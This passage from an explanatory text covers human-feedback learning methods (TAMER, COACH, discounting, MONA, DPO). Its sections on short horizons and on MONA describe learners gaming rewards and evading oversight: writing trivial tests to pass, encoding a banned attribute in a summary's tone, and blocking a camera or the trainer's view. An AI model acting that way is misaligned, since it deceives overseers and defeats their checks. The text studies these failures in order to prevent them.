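*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also dropped the trace. Trainers rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, which gave a value for every step. The software then shifted all the ratings back by a constant, 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two games in which the agent searched a maze. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption for continuous ratings and makes credit assignment much simpler. One reason it may work is that a pointer moves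 gradually, so a rating matched to a step slightly too early or too late is usually close to the right one, whereas a single key-press matched to the wrong step can teach the agent the opposite of what the trainer meant.

Zhang and colleagues chose the shifts from preliminary trials on themselves and applied them to 50 participants. Arakawa and colleagues would object that delays vary with concentration and with the difficulty of the situation. Such differences may matter, since people with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in the quicker of Zhang and colleagues' two maze games, where the agent chases a moving opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that faster responses matched the agent's actions better, but quick people may also be better at following a fast game.

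### Measuring a trainer's delay

The reflex test in that study is easy to copy. Participants did six trials, clicking as soon as the screen changed from yellow to green. The researchers averaged the reaction times, leaving out early clicks and anything over two seconds. The average is a lower limit on how long people take to respond to a robot's movement, because noticing a colour takes less thought than deciding whether the movement was good.

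Logs of real training give a more realistic figure. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), a plot of the trainer's signals against the robot's behaviour showed a delay of about 20 steps, or 660 milliseconds. To get a distribution of delays, a developer could have the robot play back a recorded session with obvious mistakes at known times and measure how long the trainer takes to respond to each. The developer can then use the resulting histogram directly as TAMER's f(x). The test should use the actual task, since even the two GUIDE shifts, which the same people chose, differ by a factor of two.

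The developer can also estimate the delay from the trainer's signals. They hold back some of the attempts, fit the reward model to the rest using several different delays, and keep the delay that best predicts the signals on the held-back attempts.

A wrong setting affects the robot's behaviour. If the assumed delay is too short, criticism is applied to whatever followed the mistake, so the robot stops recovering from errors and may repeat them. If the delay is too long, criticism is applied to the actions before the mistake, and the robot becomes less likely to start a movement that it used to perform well. A window that is too wide mostly slows learning. None of these signs is conclusive, because a trainer who changes her standards can produce similar behaviour. Playing back the recorded mistakes would help to distinguish the two causes.

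### When the consequences come later

Adjusting the delay doesn't help if the trainer can't see right away that an action was bad. Suppose the arm puts the cup down too near the edge of the shelf. A minute later, while the arm is reaching for a plate, the cup slides off and the trainer presses −. A window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds assigns the criticism to the reach for the plate. A one-minute window includes the bad placement, but also about 400 other steps, so the placement gets a credit of only 0.0025.

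TAMER relies on the trainer to foresee that the cup will fall and press − when the arm lets go of it, just as she foresaw the spill when the wrist rolled. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work. The constant 2-second shift for bowling may already include some of this delay, because a trainer probably waits to see where the ball is heading before judging the throw.

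An annotator watching a recording can see the robot fall and doesn't have to predict it. But a single label for the whole attempt doesn't identify which movement caused the fall, so the software has to infer it. Similarly, a label for a language model's whole answer doesn't identify which words led to the judgment.

### Taking over too late

Timing also matters when the person takes control of the robot instead of pressing a key. It is then clear which actions were the person's, but the robot learns only from situations in which someone stepped in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns from the recording to avoid hitting trees but not to stay on the path.

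The researchers isolated the effect of delayed takeovers using a simulated humanoid and a software expert. They trained the robot with HG-DAgger, a standard method in which the robot imitates what the expert does during takeovers. They used three datasets of equal size that differed in how much error the expert had tolerated before stepping in. The robot's final reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Because the researchers defined delay by accumulated error rather than seconds, we can't tell from these figures how much an extra half-second of reaction time would lower the reward.

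In the proposed remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the expert rates how late each takeover was, and can do so after all the driving is over. Level 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake. Level 2 includes mistakes that would have led to a crash within ten steps. At level 3 only an immediate takeover could prevent the attempt from ending, and at level 4 it was too late. The software turns these levels into comparisons. If the expert took over at level 3, the preceding stretch must have been worse than one that the expert watched at level 2 without intervening. But a quiet stretch at level 3 could contain larger errors than one that prompted a takeover at level 1, so the software doesn't compare those two. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to score how bad each action was, and trains the robot both to imitate the expert and to avoid actions that score badly.

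Human experts tested LfDI in three simple driving simulations. The researchers asked them to tolerate more error as the car improved, so some of the delay was deliberate, but Zhu and colleagues note that at other times the expert reacted too late. On a four-lane highway, with more than 2,200 takeovers, 34% of LfDI's drives ended early in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for EIL, an earlier method that treats the moments just before a takeover as bad. A system trained on 2,200 human comparisons between clips had 83% of its drives end early. LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout, where 24% of its drives ended early against 36%, and at an intersection, where the figures were 40% and 45% and the two methods completed about the same share of turns. On the highway, LfDI's figure rose from 34% to 58% when it used the level of delay the researchers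 had requested instead of the one the expert reported.

Taking over as early as possible isn't always best, however. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six points at which a software expert could take over in a simulated task that involved opening a drawer and grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. For each takeover point, the robot trained on the same number of expert actions. Its success rate was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An immediate takeover wastes much of the data on things the robot can already do. This fits with the humanoid result, because the expert here was waiting while the robot performed competently, not after it had made a mistake.

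Zhao and colleagues tell late takeovers from early ones by two signs that anyone with the logs can check. A takeover is late if the expert's first movement undoes the robot's last one, and early if the robot would have done much the same as the expert for the first few actions.

Faster reactions would prevent only some late takeovers. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in after progress had stalled, and their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds to let a robot stuck against a wall try to free itself.

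Another way to avoid the delay is to show people what the robot is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, displayed the next 1.5 seconds of a real arm's planned motion in a headset so that the operator could take over before an error. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on ordinary corrections. When the robot simply imitated the corrections, however, early ones did not consistently improve its success rate, which rose on two of four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell from 48% to 40% on towel folding.

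The gain appeared when the software also used the plan that the operator had rejected, training the robot to prefer the correction to the plan. With that method, early corrections beat ordinary ones on all four tasks, for example by 68% to 36% on towel folding. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Because the robot never carries out the rejected plan, the plan and the correction start from exactly the same position, unlike most pairs of real robot movements.

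### What the timing of a correction reveals

A robot can also infer what a person wants from when they step in. If an arm is heading straight for a blue hole and someone stops it at once, blue is probably not the goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using data from 120 people who supervised a Kinova robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could push it at any time. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed planned routes throughout. The data covered 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

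Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's movement and the true goal. To infer the person's goal from a correction, they used the model to calculate how likely a correction at that moment would have been under each possible goal. They combined this likelihood with where the person grasped the arm and the direction of the first push.

For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned movement, combining timing and position located the goal better than either alone. When the researchers also included corrections from the end of the movement, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position alone. Many participants waited until then, when the arm was already near a hole and the position of their grasp revealed the goal. Timing also didn't help once the software had the position where the person let go of the arm, which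 was usually very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore useful for letting a robot respond while the correction is still under way.

People may step in earlier or later as the robot improves, and a developer who uses this signal has to allow for that change. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to trust a better robot more and step in later. In an earlier analysis of the block-sorting data, however, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when the arm seemed more competent.

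## Turning live approval into robot behaviour

Once the software has matched a key-press to a movement, it needs a rule for interpreting the press. Suppose the trainer presses + as the robot arm lifts the cup towards the shelf. TAMER treats the press as a value for that movement, so the arm should lift from this position unless another movement has a higher predicted value. COACH treats it as a judgement of the movement relative to the arm's current behaviour, so the arm should lift more often than it does now. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats it as reward, so the arm should move in whatever way gets the most approval over the whole attempt.

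The arm behaves much the same under all three rules after a single press, but differently over a whole session. Under the third rule, it may never put the cup on the shelf.

### TAMER: the highest predicted approval

TAMER keeps a prediction, Ĥ(s, a), of the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. At every time step, the software works through the same loop:

1. It reads h, the trainer's signal since the last step.
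2. If h isn't zero, it corrects the prediction for the action she judged: new Ĥ(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)), where α is a small step size.
3. It reads the new state, predicts the signal for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The simplest version stores a separate number for each action in each state and assumes the press came straight after the action. When the robot moves too fast for that assumption to hold, the software uses the credit formula to spread the correction over several recent steps.

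Suppose the arm can lift, wait or roll its wrist, with predictions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. It rolls its wrist, and the trainer presses −. With α = 0.2, the prediction for rolling falls to 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.4) = 0.12, so next time the arm lifts instead. Most reinforcement learners try random actions to find better ones, but Knox and Stone found that TAMER rarely needs to. A good trainer keeps criticising an unwanted action until its prediction falls below that of another action, which the robot then tries. This doesn't work for a useful action that the trainer doesn't know about.

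TAMER relies on the trainer's foresight and never adds up future approval, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into ordinary prediction from labelled examples, which is much easier. However, Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a model used this way can represent a policy but not a general goal, so the trainer has to micromanage the robot's behaviour.

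### Fast learning with a low ceiling

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and nineteen trained it on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. Nobody told the trainers how the software learned. They had two keys and were told to get the best score they could.

The Tetris trainers practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported results from the third. By the third game, the software cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for methods that learned from the game's score without a trainer.

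| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The best of the other methods eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER, but had learned nothing useful after 500 games. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play further.

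In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tuned one copy of Sarsa(λ) to do well over 3 attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, TAMER beat the first copy throughout and the second for the first five attempts, after which the second caught up. Software trained by the best five people beat both copies throughout, while software trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the copy tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

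*Deep TAMER* extended the method in 2017 to a task where the software's only input was the pixels on the screen. It stored every feedback signal so that its neural network could learn from each one repeatedly. Nine people each gave 15 minutes of feedback on the Atari game Bowling. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels, but all nine Deep TAMER networks at least matched their own trainer's score, and six beat it. A trainer who can recognise a good throw can therefore teach the software to play better than she does.

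### COACH: better than usual

COACH treats a signal as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose in that state.

Suppose dropping the cup is worth 0, putting it on the table is worth 5, and putting it on the shelf is worth 10. If the arm almost always drops the cup, V is close to 0 and putting it on the table has an advantage of about +5. Once the arm almost always uses the shelf, V is close to 10 and putting the cup on the table has an advantage of about −5. A trainer who signals advantages will therefore praise the arm for using the table at first and criticise it for doing so later, much as people judged the virtual dog's detour more kindly when the dog had behaved badly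 before. Her praise for using the shelf will also fade, because an action that the arm always takes has an advantage of zero. Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although MacGlashan and colleagues note that fatigue could also explain this.

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic learner, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model that estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's signal instead. It has no model of the trainer and adjusts the policy directly:

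change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the list of numbers that determines the policy, π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and f is the trainer's signal. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rarely chosen actions a larger correction, to make up for the trainer having fewer chances to judge them.

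Suppose the arm is equally likely to lift or to roll its wrist, and a preference score for each action determines these probabilities. The arm rolls its wrist and the trainer presses −. With α = 0.5 and a standard softmax policy, the rule lowers the score for rolling and raises that for lifting, each by 0.25. The probability of rolling falls from 50% to 38%. If the trainer had pressed nothing, f would have been 0 and the policy would not have changed.

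If the trainer's signals equal the advantage on average, this rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve. The rule also works on average if the trainer adds the same amount to the signal for every action in a given state, because this doesn't favour any action over another.

The guarantee is weaker if the trainer's signals mean something else. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered a trainer who signals only the immediate reward of each step, and another who signals 1 for the action she would have chosen and 0 for any other. In both cases COACH can settle on a poor policy because its update leaves out the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns about 4 immediately and 14 in total before discounting, while going right earns about 10 immediately. Left is better only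 if γ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless because it behaves as if γ were 1.

The E-COACH variant multiplies the update at step t of an attempt by γᵗ, so later steps count for less. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, E-COACH did well with both kinds of signal and with advantages. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards, because it relies on feedback that accounts for an action's later consequences, and had some difficulty with advantages.

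### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a robot that could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. Hand-designed filters picked out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top in its camera image. The trainer, one of the co-authors, gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller and couldn't see what the software extracted.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes including the time to check that it worked:

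- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from a nearby ball and turning away from a distant one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in parts. For the back-and-forth behaviour, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away when close, then to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, it alternated between them. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer lured it there with the ball and gave the large +4 signal that rewards a long stretch of behaviour. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

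TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. MacGlashan and colleagues had expected the lure to fail, because TAMER can't reward a long history of actions. The back-and-forth behaviour failed because the robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

They reproduced the forgetting in a simpler test. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first gave many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, then taught the robot to move forward when the cylinder was alone. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

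For example, with invented numbers, suppose the rapid rewards added up to a prediction of 5 for staying, while the prediction for moving forward was 3. The single press gives a signal of 1. TAMER treats 1 as the correct value for staying, so it lowers its prediction. With a step size of 0.6, the new prediction is 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the 3 for moving forward. COACH would make staying more likely, because the signal is positive.

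The forgetting comes from treating the signal as an absolute value. It would happen just as easily in a simulation, or with ratings given afterward. Developers using TAMER can reduce it by telling trainers to keep the strength of their praise constant, though the dog experiment suggests people find this unnatural.

The TurtleBot study is weaker evidence that COACH is the better method overall. The only trainer was an expert who knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suit it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and give no success rates.

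### Adding approval up over time

The third rule treats the trainer's signals like the points in a video game. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted signal that will follow an action. When the robot takes action a, receives the signal f and arrives in state s′, the software makes this update:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (f + γV(s′))

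V(s′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. Suppose the estimate for lifting is 2, the trainer gives +1, and the highest estimate in the new state is 4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.5, the new estimate for lifting is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4) = 3.3. Most of the increase comes from predicted future signals.

Planning ahead like this would let a trainer specify a goal without judging every step towards it. She could give −1 for each step and 0 for reaching the goal, and leave the robot to find the quickest route. If something blocked that route, the robot could find another, perhaps one she hadn't thought of.

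Earlier researchers had discounted human signals heavily. In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* compared six earlier projects with their own, TAMER. Discount factors below 0.9 are rare when a program supplies the reward, but three of the six used 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER used 0. Another project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a signal one second away counted for about 0.13 of its full value. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they proposed that it reflected a real problem with adding up human approval.

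### Why the robot might avoid the goal

People give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or Mountain Car, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their players couldn't clear ten lines a game. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the learner was usually at its worst.

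Now suppose the arm can raise the cup, lower it and raise it again. The trainer gives +1 when it rises and nothing when it falls, so the cycle earns an average of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, repeating the cycle forever is worth about

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

If putting the cup on the shelf earns 10 and ends the attempt, the cycle is worth five times as much as success. A learner that maximises total approval will therefore keep raising and lowering the cup. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The text of their 2012 paper gives the cycle's value as about 50, but in the formula beside it the value is mistakenly written as 100, the total for a reward of 1 per step. The 2014 article prints the correct figure.

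Whether the cycle or the shelf is better depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.9, the cycle is worth only 5, so the shelf is better. At 0.95, the two are equal. At γ = 1, the cycle's value has no limit, so it exceeds any finite reward for reaching the shelf.

The trainer might eventually notice and stop praising the lift. But she would have to make sure that no repeatable sequence of movements had a positive total, and Knox and Stone doubt that people can do this naturally.

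### Two experiments on the discount factor

In their first experiment, Knox and Stone held fixed the reward models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. A reinforcement learner then trained with each model for 4,000 attempts, using discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The learners often started well, then got worse as they found behaviour that brought more predicted approval. Knox and Stone watched the car under five of the models at γ = 1, and it drove in circuits each time. The learner had become better at collecting approval while getting worse at the task, since all 19 models predicted more approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

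However, the trainers had taught a learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0, and they might have given different signals to one that planned ahead. The second experiment therefore set γ before training. In this experiment, 42 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

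The software planned by repeatedly updating the value of every cell:

V(s) = the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all available actions

It did this about 40 times between moves, so the robot's behaviour stayed close to the best possible for the current reward model. If the robot failed to reach the goal, the cause was therefore probably what it was maximising rather than poor planning.

Success became less common as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, the difference was highly significant at γ = 1, significant at 0.9 and not significant at 0.7. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total. A robot using one of those models would have avoided the goal forever if it had maximised approval with γ = 1. Two later papers by Knox and Stone give this share as 66.7% and 86.6% in their introductory summaries, but 35 of 42 is 83.3%.

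Some trainers adapted, and at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most of them gave more criticism than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who mostly criticised had still created a positive loop.

Neither experiment used a physical robot, so the problem doesn't depend on one. It can arise whenever a learner adds up scores over attempts of varying length. Pairwise labels leave the zero point of those scores arbitrary, so they can cause the problem too.

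In a small task, an auditor can check for the fault directly by searching the reward model for loops with a positive total reward. In a larger task, the warning sign is that predicted approval keeps rising while the robot completes the task less often.

### Tasks that never end

Looping can earn a robot more approval than finishing, because approval stops when it reaches the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone removed this penalty for finishing by making the task continuous. When the robot reached the goal, the software treated its return to the start as another move, so approval from the next trip counted towards the value of finishing this one. For the arm, putting the cup on the shelf would lead to another cup and more chances to earn approval.

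Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment this way, with 20 to 23 people left in each group after excluding unusable data. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the goal five times. They describe this as the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted learner with live human reward.

They then tested what the successful robots had learned. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells off the best route. When an obstacle blocked the route just before the goal, nine of the 19 found a way round, compared with one of 12 trained at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values. The robots trained at γ = 0.99 seemed to have learned something about where the goal was as well as how to get there. Part of the difference could come from experience, because robots with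 different discount factors may have visited different cells during training.

The remedy worked less well when the software couldn't update every cell. In large tasks, a learner usually focuses on states it can reach soon. With a planner that did this, the robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 when the planner updated all cells equally. Knox and Stone suspect that praise makes familiar cells look valuable while unexplored ones stay at zero, which keeps the robot near places it has already visited. A robot arm with a camera has far too many states to update them all, so this result matters more for real robots than the success in the small grid.

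### Penalising wasted time

Another remedy is to add a negative task reward at every step. The cup-lifting cycle earns 0.5 per step. With a task reward of −1 per step, it would instead lose 0.5 per step, for a total of −50 at γ = 0.99, and the shelf would become the better choice.

A smaller penalty may not be enough. With a penalty of 0.2, the cycle is still worth 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, three times the 10 for finishing immediately. Finishing is worth more only if the penalty exceeds 0.4, and the developer can't work out this threshold without knowing how generous the trainer will be. To include a bonus for success in the task reward, the developer also needs a way to detect success automatically, which may be impractical in the very tasks for which people choose live approval.

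If the penalty is very large, the arm may drop the cup just to end the attempt. The same can happen when a trainer gives only criticism. Knox and Stone showed this risk by adding a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. When falling into the pit ended the attempt, a robot that received only negative signals would do best by heading for the pit. In the 2014 article, they reject making all signals negative because it works only if every ending is a success and prevents the trainer from showing which endings are good.

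γ = 0 is therefore the safer starting point for a task that ends at a goal. A developer who needs the robot to plan ahead can make the task continuous or add a time penalty. They should then compare the robot's completion rate with its predicted approval throughout training.

### A short horizon as a safety measure

Adding up approval also gives a learner an incentive to influence future judgements. Suppose the arm can push a box in front of the trainer's camera, so that she misses its mistakes and presses − less often. If the software adds up future signals, the drop in criticism raises the estimated value of pushing the box, even if she disapproves of the push. TAMER counts only her signal for the push itself, so training doesn't reward the robot for making later approval easier to get.

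Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 clip comparisons, proposed a more ambitious form of this idea in 2014, called "approval-directed agents". Arbital's *Approval directed agents* starts from the worry that machines as intelligent as people could shape the future to suit their own objectives. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes the alternative, in which the machine picks the action that its human operator would rate most highly on reflection, whereas a goal-directed machine would maximise a function that scores outcomes. TAMER is only crudely approval-directed, because it predicts a quick key-press and not what the trainer would conclude after thinking it over.

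Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested whether a short horizon prevents this kind of manipulation. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of adding up future rewards, a MONA learner maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA learner has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later state or reward. An ordinary learner has an incentive to influence all of them.

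The MONA researchers looked for plans in which several steps together earn a high reward for behaviour that the designers didn't want. In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, which used the same reward signals, the model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

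In the second experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, but the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary learner never mentioned nationality but encoded it in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA learner's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

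The third experiment used a small grid in which a camera ended the attempt when it detected the robot pushing a box into a hole. The ordinary learner blocked the camera with one box so that it could score by pushing both in, despite a small penalty for every step. A MONA learner with accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended.

### Where the protection stops

A short horizon helps only if the overseer judges an action before seeing how it turns out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results: a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The learner again encoded the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the copy responded to the tone.

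Live trainers often wait for results too. In *Deep TAMER*'s Bowling task, they tended to watch how many pins fell before judging a throw, usually 2 to 4 seconds later. Waiting did no harm there because the fallen pins were an accurate measure of success. But if a robot could affect what the trainer saw, approval given after the result could reward it for misleading her.

How the software assigns credit can also lengthen the horizon. With COACH's slow-fading trace for +4 signals, a robot could learn to take an action because it led to praise later. A developer who wants the protection of a short horizon has to set γ to 0 and also keep the trace or credit window short.

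MONA doesn't prevent a single action from fooling the overseer, because the learner still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. Removing the incentive from training also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have learned to manipulate people in some other way.

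The other limitation is that a robot that relies on its trainer's approval won't learn a good plan if she can't see why the first step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo in a 2016 match, which top players thought was a mistake until they understood it later. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues expected this drawback to outweigh the benefit for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

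Knox and Stone's blocked-route experiment shows the drawback on a much simpler task. Of the eleven robots that found a way round the obstacle, nine had trained at γ = 0.99 and none at γ = 0. The planning that let them find a route no trainer had approved could, in a riskier setting, lead a robot to the camera.

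## Turning pairwise labels into language-model behaviour

An annotator's choice between two answers affects a language model only after developers have collected thousands of such choices and trained a new version of the model on them, whereas a trainer's key-press can change a robot's next movement.

### From choices to a trained model

The bread example follows the standard procedure, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) traces back to work from 2019. Annotators choose the answer they prefer from each pair of the language model's answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the stored choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

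The reward model is often a copy of the starting model with a new last layer. The original last layer gives a probability for every possible next word, while the new one gives a single score for the whole answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that the reward model is built on a language model because it has to understand language. In that project, people picked the best of four answers, which made better use of the time they spent reading the question.

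In the last stage, the language model writes an answer y to a question x, and the reward model gives it a score, r. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then trains the language model to increase

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

As in KTO, π is the answer's probability under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the starting model. β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.1 and the starch answer scores 1.2. If training has made that answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.3, which leaves 0.9. A strange answer that scores 2.0 but has become a million times as likely loses 1.4, which leaves 0.6.

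Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model might keep giving the same high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every word to limit overoptimisation, in which training raises the predicted judgement so far that real quality falls.

The best possible model for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

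### Skipping the reward model

If the scores determine the best model, the best model also determines the scores, apart from a constant for each question:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + constant for question x

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula when both answers are to the same question. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and trained the model directly on the choices. This is how direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The language model doesn't have to write new answers during training either. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for one label is

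loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Long answers have tiny probabilities, so their logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the starting model gives the starch answer a log-probability of −120 and the dry-air answer −115, so the worse answer is more likely. Before training, π equals π_ref, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, both answers have a log-probability of −118. The starch answer has gained 2 and the dry-air answer has lost 3, so their log ratios differ by 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is now −log σ(0.5) = 0.47.

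Training gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In this example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 before training to 0.38 afterwards. If the gap had been 5 in the wrong direction, the weight would have risen to 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

DPO can also make a preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap. If both answers had fallen to −122, the starch answer would have lost 2 and the dry-air answer 7, and the loss would again be 0.47. Some researchers add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) and saw no benefit, but their preferred answers hadn't become much less likely anyway.

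Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO with a reward model.

### Which words led to the choice

An annotator's choice doesn't need correcting for reaction delay, but it covers hundreds of words. The dry-air answer gave the wrong cause and added three paragraphs about bread bins. The label doesn't show which of these faults led the annotator to reject it.

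DPO can't separate the two faults using one label. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so each update pushes up the probability of every word in the preferred answer and pushes down that of every word in the rejected one, all with equal weight. These pushes cancel only where the two answers open identically. Over many labels, the pushes on harmless words go in both directions and largely cancel, while those on words that people dislike add up.

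The reward-model procedure has the same problem, because the reward model scores the whole answer. PPO deals with this by training another network to predict the final score from the words so far. If the prediction is 0.9 before the model blames dry air and 0.3 afterwards, the words blaming dry air get an advantage of −0.6.

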